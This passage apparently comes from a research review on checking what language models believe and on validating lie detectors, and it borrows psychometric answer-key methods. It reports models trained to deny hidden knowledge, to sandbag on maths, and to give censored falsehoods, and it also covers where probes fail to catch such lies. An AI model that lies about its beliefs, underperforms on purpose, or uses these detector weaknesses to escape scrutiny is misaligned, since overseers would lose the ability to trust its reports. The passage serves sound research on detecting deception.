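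The researchers also measured which tools the models chose for tasks where each choice implied a position. These choices shifted too, though not always by the same amount as the stated positions. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its choices, well above the rate for its stated positions, while GPT-5 changed 40.6%, well below the rate for its stated positions. If a belief should guide action, these changes make it less likely that the models only changed their wording. But a model that had taken on the viewpoint of a text would also choose different tools.

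If new evidence had caused the models to change their positions, removing it should have made those changes less frequent. Geng and colleagues blacked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each political question. On a selection of ten questions, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its positions after reading the redacted conservative texts, compared with 90% after reading the full texts. This suggests that the general slant of the text mattered more than particular arguments, although the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning and could have missed some that contained relevant arguments.

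They measured only statements and choices, and they note that neither has to match an internal belief. A probe trained on facts would be hard to check here because most of these questions have no agreed answer. Repeating the question in a new conversation wouldn't help, since the model would lose the context and return to its default. A better check would be to ask the model in the same conversation to set aside any viewpoint it has adopted and answer again. Smith and colleagues found that a similar instruction almost always made Gemini identify itself correctly after MASK's role-plays. If the original position came back, the model would more likely have been playing a temporary role, whereas a change of belief would become more plausible if the new position persisted.

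## Can a model's belief be checked without a probe or a direct question?

Asking a model to set aside an adopted viewpoint is informative only if the model then answers honestly. To test a measure of belief on a model that answers dishonestly, researchers need statements that they already know the model disbelieves. But they can know this only by using another measure of belief, which they must also validate. This is a version of what psychologists call the criterion problem. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method already detects.

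The usual criterion for what a model believes is its neutral answer. A lie-detection competition described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* also used this criterion. It fails if training has taught the model to give the same false answer everywhere. A model can also confess falsely when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained it to have. It confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

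### Three explanations for a trained falsehood

Researchers often create test cases by training a model to say something false, such as that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue and be lying. Training may instead have changed its belief, so that the claim is sincere. Or the model may only have learned to produce certain words after certain questions, without drawing on any belief about the sky.

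Smith and colleagues argue that knowing how researchers trained a model doesn't settle which of these has happened, because standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing how it responds to an obviously sceptical owner would be more informative than hearing it whine again. Smith and colleagues add that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may have come to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

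Training a model on documents that present a false claim as true looks more like teaching it a belief, but researchers still have to check whether it worked, using much the same tests they would use on any other model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't check by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, although this limits which beliefs researchers can study.

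Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained in earlier work and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The builders of three families had checked only that the models showed the intended behaviour. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming. A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model may be correct.

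### Tasks that need the belief without naming it

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each acts on some hidden information or policy and denies it when asked directly. Four treat the user as a woman or a man, two make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, and the other seven have habits such as inventing citations.

These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers first discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. In one response they kept, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then writes in its answer that it has no information about the user's gender. However, the training examples also contained written reasoning, so a model could have learned to write such sentences without relying on them.

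The researchers therefore gave the gender and maths models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. This is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, except that nobody alters the model's activations. In one task, the user asks for a French translation of a message about going to a bakery and being pleased with the trip. French marks the speaker's gender here, so a model that believes the user is a woman should write "allée" and "contente" instead of "allé" and "content".

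The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases on average when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to treat the user as female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues don't expect even a fully coherent model to reach 100%, because it can sometimes give a suitable answer without using the belief. On 94% of new questions, some disguised as word puzzles, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. That figure, like some of the gender results, depends on what the models write in their reasoning. The other seven models weren't tested this way, so the evidence for their beliefs comes only from their reasoning.

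How strongly a translation supports a belief depends on what the model would write without that belief. French speakers often use masculine forms when they don't know someone's gender. Suppose a model that believes the user is a woman uses feminine forms 80% of the time, and a model with no view uses them 5% of the time. One feminine translation then multiplies the odds that the model holds the belief, rather than no view, by 0.80/0.05, or 16. If a model that believes the user is a man uses masculine forms 99% of the time and a model with no view uses them 95% of the time, one masculine translation multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Researchers can estimate the rates for a model with no view by giving the same tasks to the untrained model.

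### Lie detectors on the checked models

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities. The first is a probe trained on facts that came after instructions to be honest or dishonest. The second is their "did you lie?" probe. The third checks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement.

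The table compares lies that a prompt induced in the base models with lies told by the trained models. The balanced accuracies are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
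| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the alarm thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers. At its threshold, the instruction-trained probe performed close to chance despite its AUROC of 0.75.

The researchers put the gender secret in a prompt for the base Qwen 3.5 model to test whether fine-tuning had caused the remaining problems. The instruction-trained probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance, at 0.50 and 0.51, so they work poorly on this kind of secret even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its problems on the trained gender models.

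We can't tell from that what fine-tuning changed. The trained models may not have held the belief while denying it, or they may have held it in a form that the probe detected less well. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training can make true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. Cooney and colleagues trained a new detector for each model, which should help if the relevant direction had only moved, but not if no single direction still separated the two kinds of answer.

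A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read each model's reasoning and answer and judged whether the model had lied. The researchers' method of verifying beliefs favours this judge, because they kept a lie only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the contradicting belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.95 and 0.97 for the two base Qwen models but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

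Smith and colleagues had warned about labels that depend on written reasoning. Any lie that a model doesn't write out gets the label "honest", so the test can't show whether a detector would catch it. Selecting lies this way could also make the other detectors look better than they are, if lies that show up in the reasoning are easier to detect by other means too. Mistaken labels would make the detectors look worse. In a summary of the work, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

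### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts and measured how far those facts behaved like genuine knowledge. They used 24 falsehoods, ranging from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B by giving the model a persuasive system prompt, editing the parts of the model associated with the fact, or fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

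One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model applied it elsewhere by asking it for smart-oven code, a description of safety rules in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

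Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the false facts in such tasks, while edited models seldom did. The researchers then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, but the fine-tuned models usually kept it, except for some of the most implausible facts. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning also made little difference to the beliefs implanted by fine-tuning.

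If the researchers had tested only indirect use, they would have concluded that the prompted models believed the false claims, even though those models gave the claims up when challenged. An ordinary truth probe would have supported the same conclusion, since it usually rated the false claims as true in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models. Slocum and colleagues infer from the challenges that the prompted models' underlying beliefs hadn't changed. But a prompted model may have believed the claim until it had reason to discount the prompt, just as a traveller trusts a misprinted timetable until someone points out the error, or it may simply have obeyed the newer instruction.

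Resistance to argument isn't a pure measure of belief either, since good arguments should change a belief. Some of the fine-tuned models were also inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter probe test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to separate the true from the false, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The researchers caution that a model may believe a claim even if a probe can tell it apart from genuine knowledge. For instance, the invented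 documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could rely on traces of that style.

### Falsehoods that the researchers didn't plant

These studies do not show whether an artificially trained falsehood resembles one that arises in ordinary development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that Chinese companies train to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They chose 90 questions, covering 12 topics, that Qwen3-32B often answered inaccurately, and compared two Qwen3 models' answers with more than 1,500 facts. They took these facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers, keeping only those that appeared at least three times in 20 answers and that another model confirmed.

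The models sometimes stated these facts, which is the first evidence that they had learned them. Qwen3, for example, usually gave false answers about the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally gave a correct one. The second piece of evidence comes from fine-tuning on examples that encouraged honesty in general and were unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten answers per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73% after it. The training examples couldn't have taught the model those facts, so it must already have contained them.

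This is strong evidence about what information the models contain, but weaker evidence that they believe the uncensored account. In another effective method, the models continued a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. As in other role-play, the models may not have believed what they wrote. Fine-tuning might also change which account the model believes. Cooney and colleagues advise researchers not to change a belief while trying to verify it. They consider it fairly safe to start a model's reply with "The answer is", but not with part of the answer.

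Casademunt and colleagues also used facts to label responses for testing lie detectors. They counted a response as truthful only if it mentioned more than half the relevant facts, contradicted none, and scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. They used GPT-4.1-mini's classifications as an upper bound on performance, although GPT-4.1-mini had no access to the Qwen models' beliefs.

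Both Qwen models came close to that bound when the researchers presented their responses as another model's work. They could therefore recognise many of their own falsehoods, which supports the view that they disbelieved them. When the same responses were presented as their own, Qwen3-32B still detected many falsehoods but also falsely confessed more often, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

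### What indirect use adds to asking

In the translation task, the model has to combine a belief that the user is a woman with a rule of French grammar to produce "contente". A policy of denying any knowledge of the user's gender would not produce the word, and neither would a general habit of agreeing or defending earlier answers. When researchers suspect that a model has a stock reply, indirect use of the belief is therefore a better test than another direct question.

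The result could still come from separate habits rather than a single belief. Training a model to treat users as women might teach it to use feminine endings, suggest certain clothes and mention certain health risks, each as a separate habit. More varied tasks make this explanation less likely, especially if they differ from the training examples. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour, so on their account a sufficiently broad set of such habits would amount to the belief. Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity would still require researchers to show that one underlying state produced the different results.

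A model may also act on what the assistant character is supposed to believe. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers fine-tuned the model on documents stating that "Qwen3" believes a claim and that the claim is false. The model acted to a moderate extent as if harmless claims of this kind were true, though it should have ignored them if it used only its own view of the facts. This effect was much weaker when acting on the claim would harm the user, and absent when the researchers put the same information in the prompt instead. Indirect use can therefore reveal a belief that the model attributes to the assistant rather than one it holds about the world.

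The weaker effect for harmful claims also shows why a model that leaves a claim out of its answer may still believe it, since actions depend on goals as well as beliefs. Smith and colleagues note that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know it wants food or safety, but we know much less about what goals a language model has, if any.

A translation in one conversation shows at most that the model held the belief in that conversation, but Cooney and colleagues' definition of a lie requires the model to hold the belief when it makes the false statement. Researchers could come closer to testing this by asking for the translation immediately after the model denies knowing the user's gender. They could then have the user mention being a man and ask for another translation. A model that was using a belief about the user should switch to masculine forms, while one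 with a fixed habit of writing feminine endings would be more likely to keep using them.

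## Which answer key does psychometric theory recommend for which purpose?

Psychologists have often had to score tests without an agreed list of right answers. They have taken their answer keys from experts, the majority, the people under study, groups known to differ, and confessions. Each source has a known fault that a belief probe can share.

### Experts and majorities

In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) describe how they changed the answer key for their test. The MSCEIT treats emotional intelligence as an ability, so it needs correct answers to questions such as which emotion a face shows. The developers at first scored each answer by the share of people who chose it, so an answer chosen by 75% of people earned 0.75 points. Other psychologists objected that such a key might miss people who understand emotions unusually well. The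 developers then recommended scoring each answer by the share of experts who chose it.

The switch made little difference overall. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, gave the test to 729 people in Belgium and scored it both ways. For whole sections of the test, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. But on 12 of the 141 items the correlation was negative or close to zero, because the experts and the majority favoured different answers.

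Fact keys for probes have similar problems. They consist of claims that almost everyone accepts, and they differ from an answer key on only a minority of items, as in the 100-proposition example.

For the revised MSCEIT, eight psychologists consulted research summaries, discussed their answers, and dropped six of the 159 items. Mayer and colleagues call this veridical scoring. Researchers could label harder claims for a fact key the same way. They should report which claims they dropped, since a probe that works on agreed claims may fail on disputed ones.

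Experts who know more can improve the answer key for an emotional intelligence test, because a person who gives better answers has more of the ability. Belief isn't an ability of this kind, and a model doesn't have more of it when its answers improve. Better experts therefore make a fact key more accurate about the world, but no more accurate about what the model believes.

### The target's own report

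Research on empathic accuracy measures how well one person infers what another was thinking. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues filmed people in conversation, had them watch the film and report their thoughts at particular moments, and asked others to infer those thoughts. The answer key is the filmed person's own report. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* argues that relying on self-reports is more or less unavoidable because thoughts and feelings are subjective.

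People may lie when they report their thoughts, or may not know their own minds. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* answers both objections for a study that used mock job interviews. The participants had little reason to lie, because they wanted useful feedback and knew that only the researchers would see their reports. It is also hard to argue that anyone else knew their current thoughts better than they did.

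A neutral-answer key also depends on self-report, but with fewer safeguards, since training can shape the model's report even without pressure. The human method also hides the report from the person making the inference, as *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* explains. Researchers can't hide the model's answer from a probe in this way, because the probe reads the activations that the model uses to produce that answer.

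Empathic-accuracy researchers also separate tracking from bias. Someone may follow every change in a friend's mood but always rate it too high. A probe can likewise rank claims in the same order as the model's own confidence while overstating that confidence for every claim. AUROC wouldn't reveal the overstatement, because it depends only on the ranking.

### Groups known to differ

The developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire from the 1940s, kept an item if psychiatric patients with a particular diagnosis answered it differently from people without one, whatever the item seemed to be about. The comparison group was mostly visitors to a Minnesota hospital, so the groups' answers could also differ because of age, schooling or background.

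Many probes are also built by comparing two groups, such as prompts that tell a model to be honest and prompts that tell it to lie. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found the corresponding fault in probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. The test set contrasted artificial multiple-choice questions with real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score well by detecting the format.

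In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend including borderline cases as well as clear ones, and asking experts which cues seem to drive the scores. They write about measuring social concepts such as novelty in texts, but the check would suit belief probes too.

Psychologists can't assign people to be depressed, so they have to accept or adjust for other differences between their groups. Researchers can instruct a model to lie or to be honest while keeping the rest of the text the same, but they can't ensure that it follows the instruction.

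### Confessions

Field studies of the polygraph often treat a confession as proof of who was guilty. Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, describes Murray's study of 552 criminal suspects. Examiners judged 239 suspects deceptive and pressed them to confess. Of these, 104 confessed, and other people's confessions cleared three. The examiners judged the other 313 suspects truthful and didn't press them. Other people's confessions later cleared 18 of this group.

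Murray counted the three cleared suspects as the only errors and reported an accuracy of 99.4%. But for 427 of the 552 suspects, no confession showed whether the examiner had been right. Ruscio points out that a coin toss might have scored as well. Examiners would have pressed about half the suspects to confess, many would have confessed, and few of the coin's mistakes would have been discovered.

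The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concludes that scoring polygraph results against confessions probably overstates accuracy. Studies that do this leave out cases without a confession, and a clear polygraph result can make a confession more likely. Researchers would overstate the accuracy of lie detectors for language models in the same way if they investigated only the responses a detector had flagged, because any lie it missed would keep the label "honest".

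Researchers can avoid this more easily than the police can, because they can investigate every response and hide the detector's score from whoever assigns the labels. But researchers can find evidence of a model's belief only in what the model outputs and computes, while police investigating a theft may have evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's mind, such as a camera recording.

### Comparing traits and methods together

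Since every answer key has faults, researchers can compare several imperfect measures. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed doing this with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of all the correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that uses the matrix, lists their criteria. Each measure should agree most closely with itself (its reliability). Two methods that measure the same trait should agree substantially, and more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method.

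The matrix below uses invented data for 400 prompts, each of which contains a claim and pushes the model to affirm or deny it. The set is balanced so that the direction of the push is unrelated to the model's neutral answers. Probes and restatement tests each measure belief in the claim and compliance, meaning how far the prompt inclines the model to affirm the claim. The belief probe is trained on the model's neutral answers, and the compliance probe on which answer each prompt calls for. In the restatement tests, the model is asked in several wordings whether the claim is true and whether the user wants the model to affirm it. Reliabilities are in brackets.

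| Invented data | Belief, probe | Compliance, probe | Belief, restatement | Compliance, restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, probe | (0.95) | | | |
| Compliance, probe | 0.60 | (0.93) | | |
| Belief, restatement | 0.30 | 0.12 | (0.80) | |
| Compliance, restatement | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | (0.78) |

The two belief measures have a correlation of 0.30, but the belief probe correlates much more strongly with the compliance probe (0.60), and the belief restatement test correlates more strongly with the compliance restatement test (0.50). These higher correlations weaken the modest support that 0.30 might otherwise give both belief measures. Random error can't explain the difference, because correcting for it raises the correlation between the belief measures only to 0.30 / √(0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

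The measures therefore seem to have more in common with measures that use the same method than with measures of the same trait. Both probes might be responding to how likely the model is to say "yes" next, and both restatement tests might be responding to the model's tendency to agree. Researchers shouldn't yet treat either belief score as a measure of belief, or average the two in the hope that their errors cancel.

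The correlation of 0.60 could arise because the belief probe detects compliance or because the compliance probe detects belief, and the matrix doesn't show which. Psychologists often have no way to tell, but here the researchers set the direction of the push themselves. If the belief probe's scores rise when the push is towards "yes", the belief probe is detecting compliance. The researchers could also reverse half the restated questions, so that a habit of saying "yes" would no longer raise the scores on both tests.

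A matrix that met all the criteria would be encouraging but not decisive, because the two methods aren't very different. The belief probe was trained using the model's answers, and the restatement test scores the model's answers. Adding a third method, such as Cooney and colleagues' French translation task, would make the comparison more demanding.

### How much of this has reached interpretability?

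There seems to be no published matrix of this kind for belief probes. An online *Case Study* of probing classifiers includes a template with two concepts and three methods, but leaves every comparison blank. It explains that standard probing studies use one method on one concept at a time.

Researchers have applied the matrix to models' self-reports. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compares two personality questionnaires, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a new questionnaire with an established one. Because both methods in each study are questionnaires, a response habit could raise the agreement between them. The second study also found a gap between self-reports and behaviour, which suggests that agreement between questionnaires isn't enough.

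Comparisons between methods for studying a model's internals are rarer, and the methods sometimes disagree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines which language a multilingual model works in internally. Probes that classify the model's representations detected language structure in earlier layers and showed less bias towards English than methods that decode those representations into words. A researcher's conclusion would therefore have depended on which kind of method they used.

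Noël applied another psychometric tool, generalizability theory, which estimates how much each measurement choice contributes to the variation in a score. Noël wrote six ways to present the same tasks as a test and six ways to present them as ordinary use, then built a probe direction from each of the 36 pairs for four Qwen2.5 models. Scores rose with model size when the probe used one pair (a correlation of 0.94) and fell when it used another (−0.82).

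Stable differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. The reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. Much of the unreliability arose because different prompts ranked the models differently.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from four small models, and they concern evaluation awareness rather than belief. Belief probes also usually compare propositions within one model, where the prompt may matter less. But Marks and Tegmark also find truth directions by subtracting averages, and Poulis and colleagues' results show these directions depend on the prompt too. Researchers should therefore build a belief probe from several sets of prompts and report the score for each.

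### Estimating errors without knowing the answers

Doctors sometimes have several tests for a disease but no definitive one. Dawid and Skene (1979) and Hui and Walter (1980) developed ways to estimate the error rates of imperfect measures from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among them. In principle, we could estimate the error rates of belief measures the same way, without choosing any of them as the answer key.

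Each measure has two unknown rates. Its sensitivity, α, is the chance that it records a belief that the model has, and its specificity, β, is the chance that it records no belief when the model has none. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) sets out the standard version of the method, which assumes that the measures err independently once we fix the true state. For a claim that the model believes, the chance that both of two measures record belief is then

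α₁ × α₂.

Applying two measures to one set of claims gives three independent numbers: the share of claims that both measures classify as believed, the share that only the first does, and the share that only the second does. These are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are each measure's sensitivity and specificity and the share of claims that the model believes. Hui and Walter use two sets with different shares of positive cases and assume that each measure's error rates are the same in both. The second set adds three numbers but only one unknown, so there are six of each. For belief, one set might be mostly common facts and the other mostly obvious falsehoods.

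The result can be badly wrong if the errors aren't independent. Suppose a probe and a restatement test are each wrong on 10% of claims, including 8% that both get wrong. Each is then wrong alone on 2%, so they disagree on 4%. If we assume independent errors and the same error rate e for both, the expected disagreement is 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 0.04 gives an e of about 2%, a fifth of the true rate. If all their errors coincided, they would never disagree, and the estimated error rate would be zero.

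We should expect such overlap between a restatement test and a probe trained on the model's answers. If training has taught a model to deny an ability that it believes it has, the denial appears in both the probe's labels and the restatement test. The two measures may well err independently given the model's habitual answer. The method would then estimate how well they detect that answer, and a researcher could mistake the result for accuracy about belief.

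A probe trained on facts may share fewer errors with a restatement test, but compliance can still affect both. Unless we assume their errors are independent, the data usually can't determine a single error rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops this assumption for groups of language models, because the models share training data and alignment methods, and gives a range of possible values instead.

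Adding more language models as judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. This matters for lie detection, where researchers often use a language model to label the lies.

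Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adapts the method to allow for correlation between them. In one setting, the smallest model tested accepted about 88% of correct answers and 79% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a majority vote over many repetitions would accept nearly every answer. The adapted method can do better than a vote, but the hidden state it estimates is whether an answer matches a reference answer. A falsehood that a model repeats every time would still be hard to distinguish from a belief.

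### One argument for each use

Michael Kane's argument-based account judges the validity of a particular interpretation or use of a test score, not of the test in general. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, researchers first state the interpretation or use, then collect evidence for each inference it requires, and broader conclusions require more evidence.

*AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a rating scheme for AI agents, divides such an argument into four inferences called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The table applies them to three uses of a belief probe.

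| Inference | Finding factual errors | Detecting lies | Learning beliefs nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Low scores go with false claims | The score separates statements the model disbelieves from those it believes | The score follows the model's beliefs on claims people can check, including its mistakes |
| Generalisation | This holds for new wordings and topics | This holds for new prompts, roles and kinds of lie | This holds across wordings, contexts and retrained probes |
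| Extrapolation | It also holds for the harder claims that users care about | It also holds for lies that no researcher prompted or trained | It also holds for claims that nobody can label |
| Decision | Catching these errors is worth the false alarms | Catching these lies is worth the false accusations | The model's belief is a good enough reason to act |

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's warning that strong evidence for one part of an argument can't make up for weakness in another. It adds that evidence from separate studies may not connect. For example, von Klinski and colleagues made a probe that withstood persona prompts in Llama and Gemma models, while Cooney and colleagues showed that some Qwen models used a hidden belief in new tasks. Together, these results don't show that any one probe reads a belief that the model also uses.

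### Finding factual errors

Someone who wants to catch false statements needs a fact key, which should include the claims the model gets wrong. Filtering out those claims would remove the errors the probe has to find. This use doesn't require evidence that the probe measures belief, and a perfect belief probe would miss every false statement the model believes.

Researchers can still train a probe on different labels from those they score it against. Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes, for example, detected errors on new datasets better than probes trained on correctness. The probe's intended use should determine how researchers score it, but they can train it on whichever labels produce the best score.

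Probes most need further testing on confident mistakes and difficult claims. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors performed close to chance on many of the errors that drew on real associations in the model's memory. Test sets of textbook facts can't show how a probe performs on questions that need an expert. A panel working like the one for the revised MSCEIT could label such questions and record where its members disagreed.

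### Detecting lies

For lie detection, the scoring key should come from the model's neutral answers, backed by evidence that these answers express its beliefs. The National Research Council notes that people taking a polygraph test may believe they are lying when their answers are factually true, or believe they are being truthful when their answers are false. A key based on facts would mislabel such cases in both people and models. A filtered key, which leaves out mistaken beliefs, is good enough for an early test, but the final test should include them.

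Researchers also need evidence that the model still held the belief when it made the false statement. To avoid the bias of the confession studies, they should check a random sample of the responses the detector labeled honest.

The guilty knowledge test, a polygraph technique, doesn't rely on confessions. The examiner might read out several possible murder weapons and record whether the suspect reacts most strongly to the real one. With five scored options, an innocent person would do so by chance about one time in five, and on five such questions in a row about once in 3,125 times. Researchers could similarly train one of two copies of a model on a secret and check whether a probe responds to the right option only in that copy. This would show that the model holds the information, but not that it has lied about it.

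The decision also depends on how common lies are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements. Among 1,000 statements, ten of which are lies, it would flag eight lies and about 50 honest statements, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. This problem doesn't show up in test sets where half the statements are lies.

### Learning what a model believes where nobody can check

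No answer key covers these claims, so the argument has to rest on other evidence. Once researchers have used easy facts to find a candidate probe, they need a second test set of claims that the model gets wrong in every neutral wording, and whose wrong answers it relies on in other tasks. The model's answers to the neutral wordings serve as the key. The probe's scores should also stay stable under pressure but change in response to good evidence.

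Most of this evidence is missing. Lu's experiments suggest that probes trained on correctness can track a model's own judgement, but they don't show that the judgements were firm beliefs. Mallen and colleagues' probes worked fairly well when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, but people could still label the hard ones. Researchers would also need a probe with a class for cases where the model has no belief, like the "neither" class of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, since a model may have no view on a question that nobody can answer.

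Anyone who wants to act on the belief also needs evidence that the model is usually right about such matters. Suppose a probe reports the model's belief correctly 90% of the time, the belief is true 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. For a yes-or-no claim, the probe's report will then be true 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

Researchers could estimate that last figure directly for questions whose answers will become known later. The National Research Council suggests something similar for polygraphs, in which examiners file the results, without acting on them, until independent evidence shows who was telling the truth. Researchers could likewise store a probe's scores on the outcomes of unfinished experiments and compare them with the results later. The comparison would show how far people could rely on the scores, but not whether a wrong score came from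 the model's false belief or from the probe misreading a true one.
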